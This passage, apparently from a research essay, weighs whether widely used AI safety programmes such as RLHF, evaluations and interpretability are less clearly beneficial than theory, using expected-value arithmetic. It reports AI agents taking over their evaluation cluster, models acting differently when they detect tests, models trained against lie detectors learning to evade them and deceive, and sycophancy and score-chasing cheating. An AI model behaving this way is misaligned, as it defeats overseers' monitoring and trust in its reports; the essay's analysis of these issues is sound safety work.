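Higher stakes and wider use are matters of arithmetic. The model makes good and bad use equally large, so a larger benefit comes with a larger harm, and more use makes both more likely. Worse odds don't follow from the model. They are an empirical claim about q. (Strictly, lowering q makes the sign less certain only until q reaches one half. Below that, people can be increasingly confident that the work is harmful.)

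A popular training method is more likely to backfire than an obscure theorem even if both have the same q, because it is more widely used. This difference in use is easy to mistake for a difference in q.

### The second heavy tail

Outside the model, a large possible benefit needn't come with an equally large possible harm. A vaccine can save millions of lives with little risk of killing millions. But Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that people who try to do a lot of good should expect some of their projects to do very large harm.

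Kokotajlo and Oprea are writing about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the best ways of improving the world. They think much of its appeal depends on the "heavy tail hypothesis", which holds that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones and account for a substantial share of all the good that altruists do. On a graph of projects' effects, these successes form a long tail on the right. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that there is also a long tail on the left, where the worst projects do orders of magnitude more harm than mildly harmful ones.

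The usual arguments for a right tail of very good projects rest on extreme examples, studies that compare many projects, and the inefficiency of the market for doing good. Each argument also supports a left tail of very harmful projects. For instance, if donors can overlook an excellent project for years, they can also keep paying for a terrible one.

Kokotajlo and Oprea then argue that a project with a big goal can crowd out a better one. Somebody else might have achieved the goal anyway. There is also a chance, perhaps a smaller one, that a more competent person sees that the job is taken and does something else. If that person would have succeeded, the loss is as large as the success would have been. For example, Karnofsky worries that one alignment method might displace another that would have worked.

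A bigger goal means more to lose, but that doesn't show that people with bigger goals get in the way more often. They could have worse odds of doing good if important goals also attract more people. In a neglected field, a successful project might have a 90% chance of doing something nobody else would have done, an 8% chance of duplicating equally good work, and a 2% chance of displacing something better. Duplicates make no difference, so the project does good in 98% of the cases where it makes a difference. In a crowded field the chances might be 20%, 70% and 10%, and the figure falls to 67%. But the project in the crowded field also makes a difference only 30% of the time. Crowding therefore gives a project worse odds while making it less likely to matter, whereas the suspected pattern is that worse odds come with larger impact.

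They also argue that multiplying many quantities tends to produce a heavy right tail. Estimating how much good it does to hand out malaria nets, for example, requires multiplying many separate quantities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so the product tends towards a log-normal distribution, which has a heavy right tail. With ten factors that are each equally likely to double or halve the result, the median result is 1 but the average is 9.3, and about two-thirds of that average comes from the best 5.5% of cases.

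However, multiplying positive numbers always gives a positive number, so multiplication can't produce a left tail unless at least one factor can be negative. If one factor alone decides the sign, independently of the others, extreme results are as likely to be good as ordinary ones, so the stakes are higher but the sign is no less certain. If several factors can flip the sign, the odds get worse. When each has an independent 10% chance of being negative, the product is positive 90% of the time with one such factor, 66% with five, and 55% with ten.

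This version of the argument suggests that research has worse odds when many steps can go wrong. That may describe agent foundations better than RLHF, because other people have to finish the theory, make it usable and decide what to do with it. If so, the research with less impact would have the less certain sign.

Kokotajlo and Oprea also point out that if nobody has studied a project's effectiveness, its possible effects range over many orders of magnitude, and they think the range includes harm. This argument rests on ignorance, so it applies most strongly to the research people have examined least.

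The philosopher William MacAskill had claimed that the value of a class of projects is close to the value of its best member. Kokotajlo and Oprea reply that a class can be harmful on net even if almost all its members do good. If 99 projects each do 1 unit of good and the hundredth does 200 units of harm, the total is −101, even though a project picked at random has a 99% chance of doing good. If MIRI's part in finding DeepMind an investor turned out to be a disaster, a hundred modestly useful papers wouldn't make up for it.

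The chance of a very harmful result also complicates the case for funding speculative theory, such as MIRI's, for a small chance of a very valuable one. Paying for many failures to get one big success makes sense if the failures have no effect, but if some do enormous damage, a funder also has to consider how likely those are.

### Why useful research might have worse odds

Kokotajlo and Oprea mostly argue that the stakes are higher. The argument that the odds are worse in AI research depends on why companies adopt some safety work and ignore the rest.

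Companies often adopt research because it helps them sell products. Suppose half of all safety ideas are commercially useful, and companies adopt 50% of those but only 5% of the others. Suppose also that a commercially useful idea has a 60% chance of doing good if adopted, because it tends to speed up AI as well, while the others have a 90% chance. The chance of doing good if adopted averages 75% over all ideas, but only 63% over the ideas companies adopt.

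The crucial assumption is that commercially useful ideas do more harm. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) gives a reason to believe this. Nielsen thinks the basic danger of superintelligent AI is the power it would give to anyone who used it, whether or not it escaped control. It might help someone find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could kill most of humanity. Alignment research reduces some risks, but it also makes superintelligence easier to develop commercially. Companies have a reason to pay for this research, which Nielsen calls "market-supplied safety", but much less reason to pay for work that stops dangerous technologies from spreading.

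Nielsen's argument counts against any alignment research that succeeds. If a theory of agents made it possible to control a superintelligence, companies would want to use it too, and the theory would lose whatever advantage it had from being commercially useless. But commercial appeal can also help, since a safety method that saves money can spread without a law requiring it.

Some practical safety work lacks commercial appeal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points to safety advances that give a company little advantage over its competitors, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Companies could adopt such work widely without using it to race each other.

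Work on current systems might also have worse odds of doing good because it directly improves those systems. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure the overlap between safety and capability. It combined language models' results on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. For chat models, the capability score had a correlation of 78.7% with MT-Bench and 62.1% with Chatbot Arena, both of which reward answers that people prefer. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%.

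So a company could raise its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model. But the correlation is between test scores, so it doesn't show that alignment research sped up AI, let alone that any speed-up did more harm than the research did good. The correlation also depends on what a test measures. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety.

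Two scores from the same safety test can differ in how closely they track general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined a test that asks models to judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with scores on a common test of knowledge, while the share of safe records that a model correctly judged safe correlated at 0.16. Researchers can therefore work close to current systems without working on something that also makes AI more capable.

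Some overlap between alignment work and capabilities work may be acceptable. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models a fund that supports alignment projects only if their measured overlap with capabilities is below a critical level by some margin. That level rises when projects produce more safety for each unit of capability that leaks out, and falls when safety is further behind capabilities. The same project could therefore be worth funding in one year and harmful in another.

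Wei Dai also argues that solving a problem brings deployment forward if leaders are waiting for the solution. In the comments on *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, Dai adds that work on a problem can therefore quickly go from good to bad once it has made leaders understand the problem.

This seems the best argument for worse odds, because the impact and the drawback both come from a company waiting for the solution. But companies may not wait. One reader pointed out that about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal over its "MechaHitler" posts, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders deploy systems with obvious faults, fixing those faults doesn't make deployment happen any sooner. Dai accepted a narrower version of the argument, limited to problems that are likely to hold up a release. Nobody in the discussion tried to list those problems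 systematically, and there may be few of them.

Finally, practical methods are easier to misuse than theorems. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that people could deliberately misuse alignment methods. A censor would have little use for a theorem about logical uncertainty, at least until somebody turned it into a method. The paper still opposes stopping alignment research, because poorly aligned models are already hurting people and the stakes rise as AI acts with less supervision.

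### Other explanations for the pattern

If practical research has more known drawbacks than theory, that may be because more people have looked for them. Wang and colleagues cite one review of 210 safety benchmarks and another of 445 language model benchmarks, both of which found recurring problems with what the tests measure. Nobody could do a similar review of how developers apply agent foundations, because there are hardly any applications.

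Suppose two research programmes each have ten serious drawbacks, but companies widely use only one of them. Each year of wide use has a 10% chance of revealing any given drawback. After ten years, people would know of about six or seven drawbacks of the programme in use and none of the other's. The first would look much more dubious, although the two are equally bad. Critics of RLHF can name its faults partly because hundreds of millions of people have used systems trained with it.

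Practical research also gets feedback that can improve its odds of doing good. If training makes a chatbot flatter its users, they may complain, and the company can change the training. A theorist who has chosen the wrong definition of an agent may not find out for decades. Nielsen accepts that societies have handled most new technologies by fixing problems as they arose. He expects this to work for AI in the short term, but doubts it will keep working if AI's abilities grow faster than institutions can adapt.

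Feedback also reveals common failures better than rare ones. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research has to show that there are things nobody can make a system do, while ordinary AI research has to show what a system can do. The 0.1% of test cases that a model fails are then more informative than its score of 99.9%. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million conversations. Even that estimate is too optimistic if someone is deliberately searching for failures or the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

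Some feedback could even make a positive impact less likely. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. A company that gets quick, clear results about how a method affects performance but slow, ambiguous ones about how it affects safety will probably get better at using the method to improve performance.

People can also choose which high-impact projects to pursue. Suppose companies would use any of 100 possible projects, of which 60 would do good and 40 would do harm. If funders and researchers drop half of the harmful projects and mistakenly drop a tenth of the good ones, 54 good projects and 20 harmful ones remain, which raises q from 0.6 to 0.73. They have less reason to screen work that they expect to go unused, though MIRI did screen some of its theory. With enough careful screening, research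 with more impact could be more likely to do good than research with less.

Kokotajlo and Oprea think the left tail makes this kind of screening very valuable, because stopping a disastrous project is one of the best things anyone can do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest a similar check for alignment, in which technical papers would normally include a short assessment of how irresponsible or malicious people could misuse the method. They also call for research on "worst-case AI safety", which would try to prevent an AI takeover without giving operators fine-grained control over what an AI does.

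How much screening helps depends on who does it. A researcher worried about misuse can drop a project, but companies decide which published methods to adopt, and they may prefer the ones the researcher would have dropped. People are also likely to pick projects whose benefits they have overestimated, since those look the most promising.

An apparent pattern across a few research programmes could also be due to chance. Wang and colleagues initially seemed to find a trade-off between two safety measures, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. AI safety has even fewer large research programmes to compare, and nobody has reliably measured the good or harm that any of them has done.

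## What does comparing research programmes show?

If higher-impact research tends to be less clearly good or bad overall, the pattern should show up among the best-known AI safety programmes. AI companies rely heavily on RLHF and evaluations, have begun to use mechanistic interpretability, and barely use agent foundations. People have argued for years about how much good and harm each programme does.

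### RLHF

Nearly every popular chatbot was trained with RLHF or a close variant, such as one in which an AI system gives the ratings instead of a person. OpenAI did the most to establish the method for language models, with InstructGPT in 2022. It first trained GPT-3 to imitate contractors' sample answers, then applied RLHF. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks that supplied a text to work from, the InstructGPT models added made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

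A model that follows instructions and makes up fewer facts is safer to use, but it is also easier to sell. And following instructions isn't always good. When OpenAI's researchers explicitly asked for abusive text, InstructGPT gave more abusive answers than GPT-3 did.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended the work he did on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He thought it was hard to make progress on the more difficult alignment problems before anyone had put the basic solution into practice. Several more ambitious proposals also build on RLHF. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, whose verdict is the training signal. Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements.

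The main complaint about RLHF is that it sped AI up. Christiano's "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI closer by a few days, and put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, though not the top ten. He argued that safety researchers are a small part of the field, that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would eventually have adopted RLHF anyway.

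A commenter thought this was far too low. They argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. The two turned out to be closer than they had seemed once they compared numbers. The commenter put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2–5%. Christiano accepted this and guessed that it might bring advanced AI forward by a week or two. The commenter added that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most, and should perhaps count three to five times as much. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's guess gives three to ten weeks.

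These figures are for ChatGPT, and nobody knows how much of its success came from RLHF. It was also free, easy to use and built on a better model than the original GPT-3. The commenter later argued that "Sydney", the erratic chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, had no RLHF and behaved too badly to be worth much. The claim about Sydney's training is an outsider's guess, but the example would be good evidence if the guess were right.

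Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because companies would have developed it anyway, or was harmful, because it advanced capabilities. Christiano replied that most of what any scientist achieves is doing something sooner or differently, and that a harmful effect has to be weighed against the good ones. He was right that the dilemma fails. But if RLHF was inevitable, his work brought forward both its benefits and its harms by only a little, which makes his impact smaller but no more likely to have been good.

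The second complaint is that RLHF hides problems, because it gives companies an easy way to train away visible faults while their causes may remain. Christiano answered that companies would otherwise hide the same faults with cruder methods, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its supervisors, which researchers can study.

Some of those examples have since turned up in products. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively. The company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu blames sycophancy, cheating and overconfidence in AI models on training that relentlessly pursues user approval, task completion and test scores.

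Christiano is also much more worried than he was. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current training produces models that will cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get high scores. Punishing the cheating sometimes produces cleverer cheating, and he doesn't think the available fixes are reliable yet. This is close to what critics of RLHF predicted. But much of today's reinforcement learning uses automatic scores, for example from running a program to see whether it works, and companies had good reason to develop that even without help from safety researchers.

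Opinions of the resulting models also differ. In the November post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. If both judgements are right, RLHF has been good for the models people have used so far, and its long-term effect will be good or bad depending on whether it helped or hindered preparation for future models.

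### Evaluations

Every leading company now uses evaluations to help decide what to release and which safeguards to use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI judged both models to have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and applied its strongest safeguards yet. Outsiders do some of the testing. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, ran a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the danger from misaligned agents that the companies use internally.

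Evaluations provide useful information, but the usual objection is that they may be falsely reassuring. Both the benefit and the objection were visible in the response to the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings to low, from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

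In October METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough to prevent it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

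METR agrees that the risk is low, but its reasons will probably stop applying as the models improve. The review was also fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

METR had much better access for its next assessments, but they weren't uniformly more reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Mother Jones' *The AI safety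 community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

The tests may also be getting less reliable, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) adds that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or merely taught them to do well on the companies' alignment tests.

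An imperfect safety test can do good or harm, depending on how cautious the company would have been without it. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches seven of them and passes the other 93 models. If the company would otherwise have released all 100, the test cuts the number of dangerous releases from ten to three. If the company would otherwise have been too worried to release any, the test raises that number from zero to three. Companies released new models long before they had good safety tests, so the first case seems much closer to reality, but that could change if governments made release conditional on passing.

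Evaluations have also caused trouble directly. Christiano's lectures discuss an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. Anthropic has had incidents too, and Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company made its testing environments more secure and temporarily stopped many of the evaluations that gave models internet access. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour sometimes means switching off the safeguards, a risk that doesn't arise in proving a result about logical uncertainty.

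Still, few of these critics conclude that the world would be better off without evaluations. Anthropic says that good ones are hard to build and recommends ways to build them, Cotra wants companies to disclose more evidence, and METR complains that Anthropic's evidence is too weak. Evaluations are about as widely used as RLHF, but people mostly argue about how much good they do.

### Interpretability

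Mechanistic interpretability went from almost no practical use to some within a few years. If wider use makes people less certain whether a research programme does more good than harm, doubts about whether interpretability does should have grown over the same period.

Early researchers mostly studied the inner workings of small models. One of their best-known discoveries was the induction head, a component of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears early in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway" the next time it reaches "Mrs".

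People were already asking whether this research should be public. In April 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued on LessWrong that a better understanding of neural networks often suggests ways to improve them. They didn't think one rule could cover every case, but they advised showing findings with a lot of potential for capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. Soares wrote in the same month that he still supported interpretability, but that researchers should keep private any findings that could significantly advance capabilities. MIRI had already taken a similar position on its own theory.

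The main example in this debate was Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3, a neural network architecture from December 2022. Most language models are transformers, which compare each word with every earlier word, so long texts require a lot of computation. H3 is a state space model, a type that keeps a running summary of the text and updates it as it goes. This requires less computation, but earlier state space models were worse at language.

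The researchers who built H3 used two artificial tasks to study why earlier state space models did worse than transformers on language. One task copied what an induction head does, requiring the model to remember which symbol had followed a special marker and produce it when the marker appeared again. The earlier models did badly because they struggled to recall a particular item and to compare items across a text. The researchers added a mechanism for both, and H3 matched transformers on the artificial tasks and came close to them on ordinary text.

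So an interpretability finding helped researchers design a new architecture, H3, though it is less clear that they needed it. Neural networks were being tested on similar memory tasks long before anyone described induction heads, so they could have found the same weakness without that work. H3 led to Mamba, a better-known architecture that some developers now combine with transformer layers. The finding therefore had a real capabilities externality, but probably a small one compared with the effects of larger datasets and more computing power.

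Practical uses came later. In 2025 Anthropic described an exercise in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using interpretability tools and other methods. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

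Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, Anthropic found internal patterns that seemed to represent the model's suspicion that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This is one of the better examples of a benefit, because it addresses people's biggest worry about evaluations, which is that models may behave better when they suspect a test. Google DeepMind has also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to help detect misuse of its Gemini models.

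By then the argument had moved on to training. If a probe can detect lying, a company could reward a model whenever the probe classifies its answer as honest. A commenter on Christiano's 2023 post had already seen the problem. If a second model learns only to copy the answers of a model trained this way, the first should still score as more truthful on the probe, because its training rewarded high scores. The first model has learned, in a small way, to interfere with the instrument people use to understand it.

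In 2025 thezvi called training on such signals "the most forbidden technique", because it could leave developers with a model that still misbehaves and a detector that no longer works. In early 2026 the start-up Goodfire instead promoted interpretability as a way to shape what a model learns. It reported that a model hallucinated less when trained with rewards from probes. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, defended research on the idea. He didn't know whether using it on leading models would do more good than harm, but thought it would be a mistake not to find out.

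A 2025 experiment by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave supports both the hope and the fear. They trained language models with the help of a lie detector that read the models' internal activity. With one training method, some models learned to evade the detector and deceived people more than 85% of the time. But the same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies, or when a penalty stopped the model from changing too much. Another method kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of detection. The same tool could therefore make a model more honest or better at lying, depending on details that researchers can measure and adjust.

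It's hard to say whether doubts about interpretability grew overall, because nobody polled researchers before and after. In 2023 people worried that the research would help competitors build better AI, and in 2026 they worried that training models against interpretability tools would make the tools stop working. People already had plenty of doubts when the field had hardly any practical use, so they were evidently reacting to uses they could foresee. The newer doubts apply only to using the tools in training. A company that uses a probe to catch misuse, and doesn't train the model on the result, is much less likely to teach the model to evade the probe.

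Some of the disappointment was about how much impact the research had rather than whether that impact was good or bad. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, a popular method for splitting a network's activity into recognisable concepts, partly because simpler probes were better at spotting harmful requests. Interpretability may become more useful, but the clearest change so far is that people can name the particular uses that worry them.

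### Measuring the overlap with capabilities

Arguments about individual programmes tend to depend on who is making them, so some researchers have looked for a general measure. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose that anyone who claims to have made AI safer should measure how much their method improves both the safety goal and general capabilities. They want researchers to improve safety relative to capabilities, ideally with almost no effect on capabilities.

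Hendrycks and Mazeika's example of success is anomaly detection, which means detecting when an input is unlike anything in a system's training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so a researcher could raise the safety score by building a more accurate classifier. But some methods improve anomaly detection without making the classifier much more accurate, and Hendrycks and Mazeika count those as a clearer gain for safety.

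They are more suspicious of training on human preferences. People prefer smart assistants, so training a model to satisfy them on tasks such as summarising and coding may mostly make it more capable. They also reject the argument that safety researchers should advance capabilities to study future risks, because plenty of other people are already advancing them.

*Safetywashing* applied this idea in a large comparison of existing tests. Ren and colleagues used 27 base models, which had only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models. Their combined capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' capability test results.

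Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. MT-Bench, which rewards answers that people prefer, had a 78.7% correlation with the capability score, higher even than the 67.5% average correlation between two capability tests. The computing power used in training had a correlation of 79.8% with MT-Bench results and 61.5% with Chatbot Arena results, so it predicted them about as well as the capability score did.

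Such correlations aren't evidence that alignment research does more harm than good. Even if a safety method improves capabilities, whether it helps or harms overall depends on how much it improves safety, how much it speeds AI up compared with what would have happened anyway, and how much harm the speed-up does. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves say that capabilities are not inherently good or bad.

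Suppose one method adds 10 units of safety and 5 units of capability, while another adds 1 unit of safety and no capability. If a unit of capability does as much harm as a unit of safety does good, the first method is worth 5 and the second is worth 1. If it does three times as much harm, the first is worth −5 and the second is still worth 1. The second method has the better ratio of safety to capability in both cases, but it's the better choice only when capability does the greater harm. People who argue over RLHF disagree about how harmful a unit of capability is, which no benchmark measures.

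Low correlation can't guarantee that a method's effect is good either, since a method that made models perfectly obedient could help a dictator without changing their test scores.

Most alignment researchers don't seem to think that some overlap with capabilities research makes alignment work unacceptable. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on a 2024 survey of about 125 of them, mostly under 30, recruited through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They generally disagreed with the claims that alignment and capabilities research are mutually exclusive and that nobody should do alignment research with "some probability" of advancing capabilities. They also overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capabilities research.

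The wording makes the result weaker. "Some probability" could be one in a million, as one reader objected. Someone can also worry a lot about capabilities without thinking that the two kinds of research exclude each other. Roughly two-thirds of those surveyed also seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. AE Studio, which does alignment research itself, suggests that respondents think AI is advancing too fast for safety work to change its speed much. This argument is about the size of the effect, and it fits Christiano's reply to his critics.

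The researchers surveyed were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, and least excited about theoretical work, including corrigibility. They rated how promising each approach was, which combines its chance of being useful with how much good it would do. AE Studio, which favours neglected approaches, warns against concluding that theorists should all switch to interpretability, and suspects that people like work with quick, measurable and prestigious results. Most respondents also weren't theorists, and researchers tend to think well of the approach they have chosen.

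Funders have to make similar judgements with even less data. One grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for AI safety research, expected work on aligning current kinds of systems to unintentionally advance AI capabilities more than other research would, under most views of AI. The grantmaker also thought RLHF was the technical safety work most in doubt as to whether it was good or bad overall. These were professional opinions, and the fund hadn't kept good records of which past grants turned out badly. The grantmaker thought the worst externalities of the past decade had mostly come from decisions such as founding DeepMind, not from technical safety research.

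### The four programmes together

Agent foundations has by far the smallest record of the four programmes. Its best candidate for a benefit is corrigibility. Nobody has yet been able to test whether a finished theory would mainly help people make AI safe or make agents more effective.

| Programme | Use in 2026 | Best-documented benefit | Main argued harm | Dispute over the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
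| RLHF | Very wide | Models follow instructions better and invent less | Faster AI progress, hidden faults | Strong |
| Evaluations | Wide, at all the leading companies | Information about risks before and after release | False assurance, accidents during testing | Mild, since most critics want better tests |
| Interpretability | Limited but growing | Help with finding hidden behaviour and misuse | Better architectures, models that learn to evade probes | Moderate, and strongest over use in training |
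| Agent foundations | Hardly any | The concept of corrigibility | More effective agents with bad goals | Little public argument, though q is very uncertain |

The last column is a judgement about how much people argue, and others might fill it in differently. Taken at face value, it puts the programmes in the same order as the column on use, except that evaluations and interpretability swap places. The rank correlation is 0.8, but with only four programmes, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well one time in six.

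The amount of argument about a programme is also a poor measure of how uncertain the sign of its impact is. Agent foundations attracts the least argument of the four, but its plausible values of q run from about 0.4 to 0.9, which makes its sign as uncertain as any in the table.

Even a perfect match between the two rankings couldn't show that greater impact makes the sign less certain, because the most widely used programmes are also the closest to current AI systems. Closeness makes a method easier to adopt, more likely to improve the product, and easier to find faults in. Four cases that share this confounder can't establish a correlation between impact and sign uncertainty in AI safety research generally. Separating the effect of use from the effect of closeness would require adding programmes to the comparison that are close to current systems but hardly used, or far from them but widely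 used.

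## What follows for comparing expected values?

A funder who wants the highest expected value needs three numbers to compare a theory programme with a hands-on one: the chance that the work is used (p), the chance that it does good if used (q), and the amount of good or harm at stake (m). The funder doesn't need a general rule about how impact relates to whether work does good or harm. In the simple model, the expected value is p·m·(2q − 1). This already subtracts m when the work backfires, so giving a programme extra credit for a low backfire probability would count the same harm twice.

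Suppose theoretical research has p = 0.02 and an optimistic q of 0.95. Its expected value is 0.018m, and it backfires 0.1% of the time. A hands-on programme with p = 0.5 and q = 0.52 backfires 24% of the time, 240 times as often, but its expected value is slightly higher, at 0.020m. Anyone who maximises expected value therefore has to prefer the hands-on programme. Since the arithmetic is right, people who find that unacceptable are objecting to maximising expected value as a decision rule.

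### The break-even point

Two programmes with the same m have equal expected values when

p₁(2q₁ − 1) = p₂(2q₂ − 1)

Solving for the second programme's q gives

q₂ = ½ + (p₁ ÷ p₂)(q₁ − ½)

For the theory and the hands-on programme, that is ½ + 0.04 × 0.45 = 0.518.

| Hands-on programme's q | Its expected value | Compared with the theory's 0.018m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.100m | More than five times as much |
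| 0.52 | 0.020m | Slightly ahead |
| 0.518 | 0.018m | Equal |
| 0.50 | 0 | Worth nothing |
| 0.48 | −0.020m | Does harm |

Nobody can estimate q this precisely. Getting the standard error down to 0.01, which is barely enough to tell 0.52 from 0.50, would require knowing the outcomes of about 2,500 comparable programmes after people used them, and people in AI safety disagree even about the outcome of RLHF.

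This imprecision doesn't favour the theory, though. Expected value rises linearly with q, so as long as p doesn't vary with q, only the average of q's plausible values matters. A funder who thinks the hands-on programme's q is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7 should use 0.55, which makes the programme worth 0.05m.

The break-even point also hardly depends on how good the theory is. The hands-on programme would need a q of 0.52 to match a theory that was certain to do good when used, and 0.504 to match one with a q of only 0.6. So the choice depends on whether the hands-on work is at least slightly more likely to help than to harm. Choosing the theory when the hands-on programme's q is 0.52 loses only 0.002m, but choosing the hands-on programme when its q is 0.4 loses 0.118m.

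A defender of agent foundations can reject the assumption that m is the same for both programmes. If the theory would help with superintelligent systems on which today's methods fail, its m might be ten times as large, and the hands-on programme would need a q of 0.68 to break even. If instead only the theory's p rises, to 0.05, because AI systems might finish the theory, the hands-on programme would need a q of only 0.545.

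### Finding out the sign

If researchers could recognise every harmful result and withhold it, a programme would be worth p·q·m. The hands-on programme with q = 0.52 would then be worth 0.26m and the theory 0.019m. Withholding harmful results would add 0.24m to the value of the first and 0.001m to the second, which in each case is the backfire probability times m. The higher the backfire probability, the more there is to gain from checking results before anyone uses them.

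The checking doesn't have to be very good. At q = 0.48 the hands-on programme does harm on average, but it would be worth 0.019m if researchers caught just 15% of the harmful results and withheld nothing useful.

This is realistic when harm shows up quickly and someone can undo it. OpenAI withdrew the ChatGPT update that flattered users, but only after people had used it. A company can also test whether training against a lie detector makes its model more honest or better at evading the detector, and drop the method if the test goes badly.

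It's much less realistic when the harm consists of bringing advanced AI closer. By the time anyone can estimate how many weeks closer a training method brought it, nobody can recover those weeks. Publication is usually irreversible too, because other people keep copies. Withholding a result doesn't stop another group from finding it, and a company that regrets a method may keep using it if its competitors do.

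Theorists have to decide whether to publish long before anybody applies their results, so they can only screen by guessing. Screening can also lower expected value, because secrecy can make a theory less likely to be used. If q is 0.95, even perfect screening lowers expected value when secrecy reduces the chance of use by more than about 5%. If q is 0.68, perfect screening still raises expected value when secrecy cuts that chance by almost half. MIRI's decision to keep most results private therefore makes more sense if it seriously doubted that q was high, or thought the possible harm was much larger than the benefit.

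Funders can also try to learn whether a whole programme's expected value is positive or negative before they pay for it. Suppose the hands-on programme's q is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. Its average value is zero, so a funder who doesn't know which is true should choose the theory and get 0.018m. If a study revealed q, the funder could choose the hands-on programme when q is 0.6, for 0.1m, and the theory when q is 0.4. That averages 0.059m, so the study is worth 0.041m, more than twice as much as the theory.

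### Correcting rough estimates

The calculation so far treats a wild guess at q the same as a well-tested estimate. But GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that people should hesitate more when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action. Expected value reasoning can account for part of that hesitation, because rough estimates need correcting before they are compared.

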